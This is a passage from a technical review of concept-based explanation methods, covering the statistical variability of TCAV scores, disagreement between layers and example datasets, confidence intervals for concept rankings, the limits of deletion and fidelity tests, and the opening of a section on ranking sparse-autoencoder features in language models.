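where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of random and concept pictures, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how widely their activations vary. Suppose both sets vary equally and the analyst has 50 concept pictures. The variance is then proportional to 1/50 + 1/n₁, which is 0.040 with 50 random pictures, 0.022 with 500 and 0.0202 with 5,000. Beyond a few hundred random pictures, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the concept pictures. Repeated runs hide this uncertainty if they all use the same concept pictures, as Kim and colleagues' 500 runs did.

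Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores to get a stable score. The average of s independent runs of the same size has 1/s the variance of one run. They recommend putting all the random pictures into one run to get a stable direction, which matters more for steering a network.

### Replacing the hard vote with a smooth one

*α-TCAV* disputes the advice to average several runs. Each photograph counts as either 1 or 0 in the TCAV score, and *α-TCAV* proposes allowing values in between.

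The argument starts with a model of one photograph. If an analyst computes the CAV from N examples, the photograph's sensitivity is

S ~ Normal(μ, σ²/N).

The photograph's vote is 1 with probability Φ(√N·μ/σ), where μ is the sensitivity that unlimited examples would give, σ measures the noise from the examples, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If this probability is p, the variance of the vote is p(1 − p).

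For a neutral concept, μ is 0, so p is 1/2 and the variance is 1/4, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1. The variance stays at 1/4 however many examples the analyst collects. More examples bring S closer to zero, but it is still equally likely to be positive or negative.

The smooth vote is Φ(αS). It is close to 0 or 1 when S is far from zero, and close to 1/2 when S is near zero. The parameter α controls how steeply the vote changes. A very large α gives back the hard vote, and an α near zero makes every vote 1/2. *α-TCAV* derives two useful values:

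- **α† = √N/σ** makes the vote a calibrated probability. It is the probability that μ is positive given the observed S, if every value of μ was equally plausible beforehand.
- **α\* = √(N/(s − 1))/σ** gives the same average vote as dividing the examples among s runs, with no more variance. It requires at least two runs.

The table compares the votes for a neutral concept with those for a weakly positive one, for which √N·μ/σ = 0.4. In the second row, the N examples are split among five runs, and α\* is set to match that row.

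| Vote | Neutral: mean | Neutral: variance | Weakly positive: mean | Weakly positive: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard vote, one CAV | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.655 | 0.226 |
| Average of five hard votes | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.571 | 0.049 |
| Smooth vote with α\* | 0.500 | 0.032 | 0.571 | 0.031 |
| Smooth vote with α† | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.611 | 0.078 |

Dividing the examples among five CAVs makes the score steadier, but each CAV is noisier, which pulls the average towards 0.5. The smooth vote with α\* has the same average as the five runs and about a third less variance.

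For a neutral concept, the calibrated vote has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. This is a third of the hard vote's variance, but it doesn't shrink with more examples either. As N grows, S gets closer to zero and α† gets larger, and the two effects cancel out, leaving the vote equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Keeping α fixed would make the variance shrink to zero as N grows, but the vote would no longer be a calibrated probability.

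The average vote also depends on the number of examples, which can distort a ranking. Suppose two concepts both have μ/σ = 0.1 for every photograph in a class, but the analyst has 16 examples for one and 100 for the other. Their average TCAV scores will be 0.655 and 0.841, or 0.611 and 0.760 with the calibrated vote, although the network is equally sensitive to both. Like a p-value, the calibrated vote measures the strength of the evidence that an effect is positive, not the size of the effect. Analysts who rank concepts by either score should use the same number of examples for each concept.

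*α-TCAV* recommends computing one CAV from all the examples and estimating the noise separately for each photograph. If τᵢ is the standard deviation of the sensitivity Sᵢ for photograph i, the class score is the average of Φ(κSᵢ/τᵢ) over the class. Setting κ to 1 gives calibrated votes, and setting it to 1/√(s − 1) matches s runs. With a pattern CAV, the analyst can estimate τᵢ from how much the two sets of examples vary along the photograph's gradient.

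The two pieces of advice are largely compatible. Averaging several runs reduces the variance of a hard vote, but using a smooth vote with one CAV can reduce variance more. *α-TCAV* proves this for whole classes too, but the proof assumes that CAVs are normally distributed and that the analyst knows their covariance exactly.

#### The test on birds

*α-TCAV* tested the scores on a network that recognises bird species, using ten attributes and ten species. The researchers drew 40, 160 or 400 examples, computed the scores, and repeated this 250 times for each setting. The hard vote consistently varied the most, and the smooth vote with α\* varied the least.

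Smoothing barely changed the order of the concepts. The rank correlations between the α\* scores and the averages of five runs, and between the calibrated scores and the hard votes, were both close to 1. This is reassuring for published TCAV rankings, at least where the scores are well separated. But these correlations compare one method with another, so they don't show how often a method would reproduce its own ranking with new examples.

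The choice of examples mattered more. One reference direction compared all birds that had an attribute with all birds that lacked it. Another made the comparison within each species and averaged the results, to reduce the influence of which species have the attribute. The share of photographs with positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two. With some smooth votes, scores even moved slightly further from the species-balanced result as the number of examples grew, because the CAV was settling on the all-birds direction. Adding examples makes a direction that mixes attribute and species more stable, but doesn't separate the two.

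### Disagreement between layers

The choice of layer sometimes affects TCAV scores more than the method for finding the direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used different methods to compute scores for the concept "dog" in all 1,000 classes of a standard photograph dataset. The methods' scores differed mostly by a small constant, which doesn't change the order of the classes. In further experiments, the scores depended strongly on the layer.

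Nicolson and colleagues give a theoretical reason. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a₁ of one layer into the activations a₂ of a later layer. Two CAVs, v₁ and v₂, are consistent across these layers if

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

for every input. A step along v₁ then has exactly the same effect on the rest of the network as a step along v₂.

Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, which generally makes consistent CAVs across two layers impossible. If an activation is 2, raising it by 1 raises the result by 1. If it is −3, raising it by 1 changes nothing, so no single step in the later layer can match both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent CAVs exist only if f is a linear function plus a function that repeats with every step along v₁. A trained network is unlikely to have this form.

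Scores from different layers can still agree, since two steps can have different effects and both raise the logit, but they sometimes contradict each other. In a network trained on the artificial Elements images, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. In ResNet50, "striped" had a positive influence on the tiger and leopard classes in a late layer, while scores from earlier layers suggested no sensitivity. The CAV classifiers were more than 93% accurate in every layer tested, so poor accuracy doesn't explain the disagreement.

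To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues checked whether each layer's score was above or below the average score for random directions. Their measure is 1 if all the layers are on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. With four layers, a three-to-one split gives 0.5. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ResNet50. The layers split evenly for only 5.5% of concept-class pairs for Elements and 2.1% for ResNet50, but 23% and 14% of pairs had a value of 0.5 or less. Concepts can also change rank between layers when all the scores are on the same side, so rankings may vary more than these figures suggest.

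#### The case for the penultimate layer

Aslam and colleagues propose using the penultimate layer instead of the layers just before it. Its activations feed a final weighted sum, so the sensitivity there is w · v, where w contains the weights for the class and v is the CAV. The analyst therefore doesn't have to compute gradients. In their tests, this cut running time by 13% to 32%.

The proposal relies on nearby layers giving similar scores. Aslam and colleagues measure agreement as 1 minus the average absolute difference between two layers' TCAV scores. The table shows this agreement between ResNet50's penultimate layer and two earlier points in the network (a block is a group of layers).

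| Dataset | Pattern CAVs, last block | Pattern CAVs, five blocks back | Support vector machine, last block | Support vector machine, five blocks back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Skin lesions | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Artificial shapes | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Everyday photographs | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.44 |

Agreement was usually above 0.75 within four layers of the penultimate one, but there were large exceptions. In a DenseNet trained on faces, agreement was only 0.20 for the layer before the penultimate one and almost 1 for the layer before that. Aslam and colleagues recommend support vector machines for everyday photographs, where they often gave higher agreement than pattern CAVs.

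Scores can have high agreement and still rank concepts differently. If stripes score 0.9 and mane 0.8 in one layer, and the scores are swapped in another, the agreement is 0.9 but the order is reversed. The penultimate layer also produces many ties, because each run scores either 0 or 1, as it does whenever g is linear. In Aslam and colleagues' test of the concept "necktie", pattern CAVs scored 1 in every layer of all three networks, with a standard deviation of 0. If several concepts score 1 in every run, their scores are perfectly reproducible but can't be used to rank them.

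At this layer, an analyst could rank concepts by w · v itself. If the CAVs have length 1, w · v is exactly how much the logit rises when the activations move one unit towards the concept.

### Changing the example dataset

Analysts often take concept examples from whichever dataset has the right labels. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the choice of dataset matters by using examples from two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, which classifies photographs of places.

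Ramaswamy and colleagues computed two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, one from ADE20k pictures and one from Pascal pictures. The classifiers worked well, with an average AUC above 0.85, but the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and very slightly negative for "rock". The researchers suspect that differences between the collections caused this. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones.

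These experiments didn't compare TCAV rankings. Two nearly perpendicular CAVs can still give the same ranking if they have similar components along the gradient. The evidence about rankings comes from a simpler method, which predicts the network's output from the concept labels and ranks concepts by their weights.

| Class | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
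| Corn field | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because a method can rank only the concepts labeled in the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data. This makes the ranking more relevant to the inputs the network was built for, but also preserves correlations in the training data that can make the concepts hard to separate.

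According to Rane and colleagues, earlier studies found that even small changes to the concept examples, or slight, deliberate changes to the inputs, can substantially shift CAV-based scores. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) shows that the choice of non-concept examples can also push a TCAV score towards 0 or 1. A company that audits its own network could therefore influence the result without changing the network. Outsiders can check for this if the company publishes the examples, and they can repeat the audit with their own examples.

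Ordinary noise, such as mislabelled or untypical pictures, can shift scores. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) scores landscape features, such as roads, in networks that predict where species live. It uses differences between averages partly because they are less sensitive to noise in the concept examples, and it computes each TCAV score 500 times.

### How to report a ranking

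A ranked list of concepts does not show how uncertain the order is. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, give an example using the input features of a model trained on bicycle-sharing data. They ranked the features by importance in each of 1,000 samples of 50 observations. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples, and another, in which "working day" and "month" swapped places, appeared in 29.1%.

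Their remedy is to give each feature a range of possible ranks. Applied to concepts, the method has three steps:

1. Compare every pair of concepts with a paired test, which examines the difference between their scores in each run.
2. Correct the results for the number of tests.
3. Calculate each concept's range. Its best possible rank is 1 plus the number of concepts that scored significantly higher, and its worst is the total number of concepts minus the number that scored significantly lower.

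Suppose stripes score significantly higher than grass and sky, mane scores significantly higher than sky, and no other difference is significant.

| Concept | Significantly higher | Significantly lower | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | None | Grass, sky | 1–2 |
| Mane | None | Sky | 1–3 |
| Grass | Stripes | None | 2–4 |
| Sky | Stripes, mane | None | 3–4 |

With a 5% error limit, the whole set of ranges is correct at least 95% of the time, meaning that every range contains its concept's true rank, the one that unlimited runs of the same analysis would give. Stripes, mane and grass might each rank first or second, so all three remain candidates for the two most important concepts. Neuhof and Benjamini also allow for ties, so an analyst can decide in advance that a difference of less than, say, 0.05 is too small to matter. Otherwise, enough runs would separate concepts whose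 scores are almost identical.

Separate error bars for each concept can make a consistent ranking look uncertain. Suppose stripes score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in four runs, and mane always scores 0.05 less. The two ranges overlap almost completely, yet stripes rank first in every run. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) makes the same point about Shapley values and recommends checking the gap between neighbouring features directly. Where their order is uncertain, it suggests grouping the features into tiers. For concept scores, using the same random pictures for every concept within a run makes these comparisons more precise because some of the noise cancels out.

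If only the top of the list matters, an analyst can test that part alone. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides tests of whether the K highest-ranked features, and their order, are correct, as well as procedures that identify the top K with a limited risk of error. These methods account for the variation that arises when programs use random sampling to approximate scores such as Shapley values.

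All these tests need independent measurements. For TCAV, the photographs in a class aren't independent, because the same CAV affects all their sensitivities. Treating 1,000 photographs as 1,000 independent measurements would make the ranking look far more certain than it is. Each measurement should be a complete run, with newly sampled concept pictures as well as newly sampled random ones. If concept pictures are scarce, the analyst can sample them with replacement from the existing set, although this can't reveal a bias in that set.

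An analyst can use the same runs to estimate how likely two concepts are to swap places. Suppose "stripes" scores 0.05 higher than "mane" on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 from run to run. If the differences are normally distributed, "mane" will rank higher in about 31% of single runs. If the analyst averages 25 independent runs, the standard deviation of the average difference falls to 0.02, and the chance of getting the order wrong falls to about 0.6%. A report should state which of these probabilities it gives, because a reader who repeats the analysis only once still has a 31% chance of getting the order wrong.

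These probabilities cover only the choices that varied between runs. If every run used the same layer and source of examples, a narrow range of ranks is no evidence that the order would hold for another layer or dataset. Averaging over layers would hide a reversal like the one for "cross", so analysts should report a separate ranking for each layer and source of examples.

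## Whether removing the top-ranked concepts changes the output as predicted

A reproducible ranking can still be wrong. Analysts often check a ranking by removing concepts from the activations in ranked order, rerunning the rest of the network and recording the output. If the ranking is right, removing top-ranked concepts should change the output more than removing bottom-ranked ones.

### Deletion, insertion and fidelity

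Fel and colleagues adapted three such tests from research on pixel scores. Each test removes a concept from a single input by setting the concept's coefficient for that input to zero.

Concept deletion removes concepts one at a time, highest-ranked first, and records the logit after each removal until none are left. The logit should fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Concept insertion starts with every coefficient at zero and adds the concepts back in the same order, and a larger area is better.

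The fidelity correlation checks the scores themselves as well as their order. The analyst picks many random sets S of the same size. For each set, the analyst adds up the scores φ of its concepts and measures how far the logit falls when all of them are removed together:

fidelity = corr( Σ φᵢ for i in S, g(uVᵀ) − g(u₋SVᵀ) ),

where u₋S is u with the coefficients in S set to zero. A perfect result is 1.

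As an example, take a photograph with four concepts and a zebra logit that is a weighted sum of them.

| Concept | Amount in the photograph | Weight | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Mane | 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| Grass | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Water | 1 | −3 | −3 |

The logit is 4. The next table compares three rankings against a random order. It summarizes each curve by the average of its five logits instead of its area.

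| Ranking | Logit after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 deletions | Deletion average (lower is better) | Insertion average (higher is better) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution | 4, 0, −2, −3, 0 | −0.2 | 4.2 | 1.00 |
| By gradient | 4, 2, −2, −3, 0 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.90 |
| By Sobol index | 4, 0, 3, 1, 0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.28 |
| Random (average) | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The gradient does not account for how much of each concept the photograph contains, so it ranks the mane above stripes. The Sobol index does not distinguish whether a concept raises or lowers the logit, so it ranks water second even though removing water raises the logit from 0 to 3.

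Removing the concepts in random order is an essential control, because the logit goes from 4 to 0 whatever the order. A falling curve is evidence for a ranking only if it falls faster than the random ones.

### When the best ranking is known in advance

The logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's activations, as in this example. Fel and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are all optimal on all three tests in this case. For deletion and insertion, "optimal" means that no other order of the same concepts does better.

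The reason is simple. Let w be the class's weights and vᵢ the direction of concept i. The concept's contribution is

cᵢ = uᵢ (vᵢ · w),

and the logit is the sum of the contributions plus a constant. Removing a set of concepts therefore lowers the logit by exactly the sum of their contributions, so removing the largest contributions first gives the lowest possible curve. Any score that puts the concepts in the same order as cᵢ is optimal for deletion and insertion. For a perfect fidelity correlation, it is enough that the score equals a·cᵢ + b, where a is positive and both numbers are the same for every concept.

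RISE scores meet this condition, although they don't equal the concepts' contributions. To score concept i, RISE keeps it in full, multiplies the others by random numbers between 0 and 1, and averages the logit over many draws. In the example, the scores are 4 for stripes, 3 for mane, 2.5 for grass and 0.5 for water. The order is right and the fidelity correlation is 1, but water's score is positive even though removing water would raise the logit by 3. So scores can have a perfect fidelity correlation without predicting the size, or even the direction, of a concept's effect.

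The guarantee doesn't cover the gradient alone, which TCAV uses. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies when the analyst adds noise. The gradient is constant in this layer, so VarGrad scores every concept zero and can't rank them.

The proofs also fail when later layers are nonlinear. In the earlier toy network, where either stripes or a mane is enough for the zebra logit, occlusion gives sky the highest score and every other concept zero. If the analyst breaks the ties at random, the deletion average is 2.95, which is worse than the 2.72 for a completely random order. No order gives the lowest logit at every step, because sky is the single concept whose removal lowers the logit most, while stripes and mane are the pair whose removal lowers it most.

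Fel and colleagues also ran the tests at several depths of ResNet50. Averaged over eight scoring methods, the results on all three tests improved in layers closer to the output. They take this as a reason to analyse the penultimate layer. But the part of the network that follows a late layer is also closer to linear, which makes the tests easier to pass, so the improvement is not evidence that the concepts in late layers are more meaningful.

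### Perfect results for meaningless concepts

The theorems hold for any dictionary, and their proofs don't depend on the concepts' labels. An optimal deletion curve therefore can't show that a concept's label is correct. For example, removing one unit of the "grass" direction that also encoded stripes lowers the zebra logit by 2.4, exactly as its score predicts, even though grass has no effect on the network.

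Importance scores can do well on these tests even when the concepts are meaningless. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan et al., 2026) discusses networks that compute a list of concept values and then apply a linear classifier to them. It cites earlier findings that, if the list is long enough, the classifier can reproduce the original network's predictions even when the "concepts" are random mixtures of activations. Each mixture would still make an exact contribution to the logit, so gradient times input would get the best possible result on all three tests.

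### Testing a score on its own definition

An occlusion score is the fall in the output when one concept is removed. If each random set in the fidelity test contains only one concept, the test compares the score with itself, and the correlation is 1 in any network, however nonlinear. The test is informative only with larger sets, because the fall from removing several concepts together can differ from the sum of their separate falls.

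A removal test on the vision-language model CLIP has a similar problem. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes EZPC, a method trained to approximate CLIP's predictions. EZPC gives both the photograph and the class name a value for each of 4,751 concepts, multiplies the two values for each concept, and adds up the products to get the class score. To test the explanations, Ozdemir and colleagues subtracted the largest products from this sum.

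| Concepts removed | Average fall in the score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.031 | 5.9% |
| Top 3 | 0.082 | 9.9% |
| Top 5 | 0.126 | 13.2% |
| Top 10 | 0.226 | 16.9% |
| Random 10 | Near 0 | 1.4% |

The last two percentages are 845 and 70 out of 5,000 predictions. The test can't establish Ozdemir and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP causally uses the top concepts, because nobody ran CLIP with a concept removed. The fall in the score is the sum of the products the researchers subtracted, so it had to grow as they removed more. The share of changed predictions is slightly more informative because it also depends on how far ahead the predicted class was, but it still comes from EZPC's own sum.

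The random control was also easy to beat. By Ozdemir and colleagues' threshold, an average of 490 of the 4,751 concepts were active on each image, so ten concepts chosen at random would include only about one active concept. A more demanding control would choose all ten from the active concepts.

Subtracting a concept's product from EZPC's sum differs from removing the concept from CLIP's activations. EZPC's concept directions have an average cosine similarity of 0.75, so removing the "red head" direction from the activations would also lower the values for "red crest" and many other concepts. EZPC's top prediction agreed with CLIP's on 92.9% of images in this 100-class dataset, but on only 72.4% in the full 1,000-class version. When the two disagree, even a perfect account of EZPC's sum doesn't explain CLIP's prediction.

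Building concepts into the network avoids this last problem but can make other tests circular. The network designed by Shi and colleagues also multiplies image and text values for each concept, but it adds up only the n largest products and divides the total by the norms of the two lists of values. Suppose an analyst tests whether the top n concepts are sufficient by keeping only their values for the image and setting the rest to zero. The predicted class keeps its whole total, no other class's total can rise, and the smaller image norm scales up every class equally. The prediction therefore can't change, so passing this test is no evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

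Accuracy is a better guide to whether a few concepts are enough, because the design doesn't guarantee it. When limited to about five concepts per prediction, the network averaged 71% accuracy across four benchmarks.

Removing a concept from this network can also have a smaller effect than its contribution suggests. Suppose n is 2 and the three largest products are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25, so the total is 0.8. If the analyst removes the first concept, which contributed 0.5, the third takes its place and the total falls by only 0.25, to 0.55, before any adjustment for length.

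### Deletion tests on large dictionaries

*FaCT* reports a harder test, with thousands of concepts that are shared by all classes and taken from layers well before the output. The method places a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier, so later layers receive only the reconstructed activations. The classifier uses B-cos layers, which multiply their input by weights that depend on that input. For any one image, the logit is therefore a weighted sum of the concepts' coefficients, and each concept's contribution is its coefficient times its weight for that image.

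In one experiment, researchers deleted concepts from 400 images, eight from each of 50 classes, using dictionaries of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts. They compared rankings by contribution, by gradient and by Sobol index. In both networks, deleting concepts in order of contribution made the logit and the overall accuracy fall fastest, and the difference from the other rankings was largest in the earlier layers.

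The rankings could have failed this test, whereas the CLIP test is circular. The contributions add up to the logit for the unaltered image, but removing a concept changes the activations and therefore the weights, so the fall in the logit can differ from the concept's contribution.

The comparison still makes the contributions look better than they should. The sparse autoencoders allow only 16 or 32 active concepts at each image position, so most of the dictionary is absent from any one image. The gradient for an absent concept can be large even though deleting that concept changes nothing. Multiplying the gradient by the coefficient would fix this, but the comparison didn't include gradient times input or integrated gradients.

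Because the dictionaries were so large, the researchers estimated the Sobol indices with only four random settings instead of CRAFT's 32, and even four required more than 32,000 runs per image. The poor Sobol result may therefore reflect noisy estimates as well as a weakness of the index.

A few unusual concepts can dominate a deletion curve. In the early layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions, which the researchers traced to a small set of concepts that were active on every image. Deleting these concepts, which the researchers suspect represent the average activations, damages the reconstruction of every image. When they repeated the test without allowing these deletions, the collapse disappeared, but ranking by contribution still did best. The result of the repeated test is more useful to an analyst who wants to know which concepts distinguish one image from another.

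### Activations the network never meets

In all these tests, as with zero baselines, the output may change because the activations are unrealistic rather than because the concept is missing.

Suppose every photograph has either a dark or a light background, and the dictionary has a concept for each, with one coefficient always 1 and the other 0. The logit includes the term 3 × (dark + light). This term is 3 for every real photograph, so switching the background between dark and light makes no difference. But deleting "dark" from a dark photograph sets both coefficients to 0, which never happens in a real photograph, and the logit falls by 3. A deletion test would wrongly suggest that the logit depends on whether the background is dark.

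The example also shows that the objection applies to the penultimate layer. This logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so the output is predictable for any activations, but the comparison can still involve a picture that couldn't exist. In earlier layers, the network's response to strange activations may also be unpredictable.

The analyst can replace the coefficient with its average instead of zero. If half the photographs are dark, the average for "dark" is 0.5 and the logit falls by 1.5. This is still wrong, because no photograph has a coefficient of 0.5 for "dark" and 0 for "light". It is better to replace both coefficients with those of a light photograph, which correctly leaves the logit unchanged.

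Resampling takes replacement values from other images, as Chen and colleagues did when they shuffled a concept's values. Each new value is realistic, but its combination with the image's other concept values may not be. If "light" stays at 0 and the new value for "dark" is also 0, the background has vanished again.

Drawing only values that are compatible with the other concepts prevents this but can hide real effects. Suppose the term were 3 × dark, so that the background did matter. When "light" is 0, "dark" can only be 1, so the draw changes nothing and "dark" appears unimportant. Resampling both background concepts together gives the right answer in both cases, but the analyst has to know that the two depend on each other.

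Fel and colleagues measured how realistic reconstructed activations were by their distance from the nearest real ones. On ResNet50, the distance was 0.29 for both k-means and non-negative factorisation, and 0.36 for principal components. On EfficientNetV2, it was 1.76 for k-means, 1.98 for non-negative factorisation and 2.44 for principal components. One reason for the larger distances with principal components is that they can produce negative values in a layer whose real activations are never negative.

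These distances are for complete reconstructions, with no concept removed, so they don't measure how realistic the activations remain during a deletion test. K-means does well because it replaces each image's activations with the average of a group. That average is the image's only concept, so removing it leaves nothing, and the analyst would have to swap it for another.

*FaCT* goes further by making the reconstruction part of the network, so the later layers always receive reconstructed activations. This lowers accuracy by less than 3%. But the researchers kept the pretrained weights fixed, so these layers were not trained on reconstructions, let alone on ones with concepts missing.

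Another option is to retrain the network after removing the information. The new network has been trained on the altered inputs, but it is not the network the analyst set out to explain.

Removing random concepts as a control also helps here, because random deletions produce strange activations too. The control is most convincing if removing the random concepts changes the activations about as much as removing the top-ranked ones. Otherwise, the top-ranked concepts may look important only because removing them changes the activations more.

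### Why sound tests can disagree

Researchers call a score faithful if it accurately represents what the network does, and all the tests above are meant to measure this. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the idea is incompletely specified. An explanation must make a definite claim to be accurate, but a list of important features could mean that the output depends on those features, that the features alone are enough to produce the output, or that the scores predict how much the output would change.

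They prove that three standard criteria can each prefer a different explanation. In their example, the score is 20 when all four features are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table shows three explanations, each assigning a number to every feature.

| Explanation | Top two features | Average squared error in predicting the four falls (lower is better) | Score with only the top two (higher is better) | Score without the top two (lower is better) |
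|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 1 | 6 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **7** | 5 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | **1** |

Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature. But feature 1 has its large effect only when the other features are present, and keeping only features 1 and 2 gives a score of only 1. Explanation B identifies the best pair to keep and C the best pair to remove, and all three measurements are correct.

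The disagreement arises only when features interact. If the score were a weighted sum of the features, and removed features were set to zero, the true contributions would be best or joint best on all three criteria. This also explains why tests in the penultimate layer agree so readily.

Shanklin and colleagues compare eight criteria and describe each as a combination of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the output counts as support for the explanation, and how to combine the results. Their analysis covers scores for input features, but it should carry over to concepts because concept deletion and insertion apply the same operations to concept coefficients.

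Some disagreements do come from measurement error. Two estimates of the same Sobol index can differ because one used too few random settings, which more computation would fix. A test may also measure something badly, for example by using impossible activations. Shanklin and colleagues accept that such errors occur, but argue that removing them wouldn't make all the criteria agree, because the criteria measure different things.

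Their main example is loan decisions, where American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley value, measured against an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

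Shapley values give the first two factors 2 points each, so a letter that can list only two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either missed payments or inquiries would. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

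Ranking by the effect of correcting one factor would solve this, but it would fail when two factors are both present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting one would change nothing. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice needs to be justified by the purpose of the explanation and the rules that govern it, and they don't offer a universal rule.

### What to specify before running a test

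An analyst should therefore begin with the claim that the ranking will support.

| Claim | Suitable test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The network needs these concepts | Remove them together | The output falls no more than when random concepts of similar size are removed |
| These concepts are enough | Keep only these | The prediction changes, or random sets preserve it equally well |
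| The scores give the size of each effect | Compare predicted and actual changes, using squared error | The errors are large, even if the correlation is high |
| The concept makes this input differ from a particular alternative | Swap in the alternative's values | The gap between the two outputs stays the same |

The analyst has to state the layer and the concept dictionary, what replaces a removed concept, and whether the output is a logit, a probability or a final prediction. The number of concepts removed at once matters because removing them one at a time can't show that two of them have the same effect. If the scoring formula guarantees the result of a removal test, the analyst should choose a different test.

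For example, an auditor might plan to take 500 chest X-rays with a hospital's logo and replace the logo concept's coefficient in a chosen layer with values from scans without the logo. The auditor could predict that the average pneumonia logit will fall by at least 1 point, and by more than it does for 95% of active concepts of similar size when each is replaced in the same way. Committing to these details before seeing any results would prevent the auditor from trying several criteria and reporting only the most favourable one.

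## Ranking the features of sparse autoencoders in language models

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary that could come next. It has no fixed classes like "zebra" for an analyst to explain, so the analyst has to choose an output before ranking concepts. A different choice can give a different ranking.

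The simplest output to explain is the difference between the logits of two possible next words, such as the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful" after a film review. A behaviour such as giving dangerous advice takes many tokens, so the analyst needs one number for the whole answer, such as the probability the model assigns to it or a grade from a second model. Some analysts instead explain the output of a probe trained on the model's activations. Analysing a probe takes little compute, but the probe may rely on information that the language model itself doesn't use.

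The concepts to rank are the features in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). There can be thousands or millions of them. One public SAE for the small model Pythia-70M has 32,768 features, of which at most 16 are active on any token. Each feature has a separate coefficient for every token, so its importance score has to combine coefficients across tokens. Analysts label the features afterwards, usually by reading the texts where each feature's coefficients are highest.

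### Active, predictive or influential

Analysts rank features by how strongly the features activate on the target text, how well they predict a label, or how much altering them changes the model's output. For example, an analyst might rank features to find out why a model tends to predict "wonderful" after positive film reviews.

| Feature | Average coefficient on reviews | AUC for predicting a positive review | Change in preference for "wonderful" when removed |
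|---|---|---|---|
| Film vocabulary | 6 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Exclamation marks | 2 | 0.80 | −0.1 |
| Praise | 1 | 0.70 | −1.5 |

A different feature ranks first in each column. The film vocabulary feature is active on every review, positive or negative. Exclamation marks are more common in positive reviews, but the model hardly uses them.

In an example from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026, *Circuits Updates*) asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both activated on the word "green". The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. The texts that activated them most strongly looked alike, and both features directly promoted green-related words in the model's output. Suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature turned out to concern colour codes. When the model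 was asked for the hexadecimal code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Given only the texts that most strongly activate each feature, Claude scored 0.457. Adding information about which later features each candidate connects to improved the score to 0.381, and the best combination reached 0.355. The test was small, but it suggests that the texts analysts use to label features are of little help in identifying which feature matters.

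### Estimating every effect at once

Altering features one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each feature, which is impractical with millions of them. A first-order estimate needs only the gradient, which a computer can calculate for all the features together:

effect of feature i ≈ Σₜ (u′ᵢₜ − uᵢₜ) · ∂F/∂uᵢₜ.

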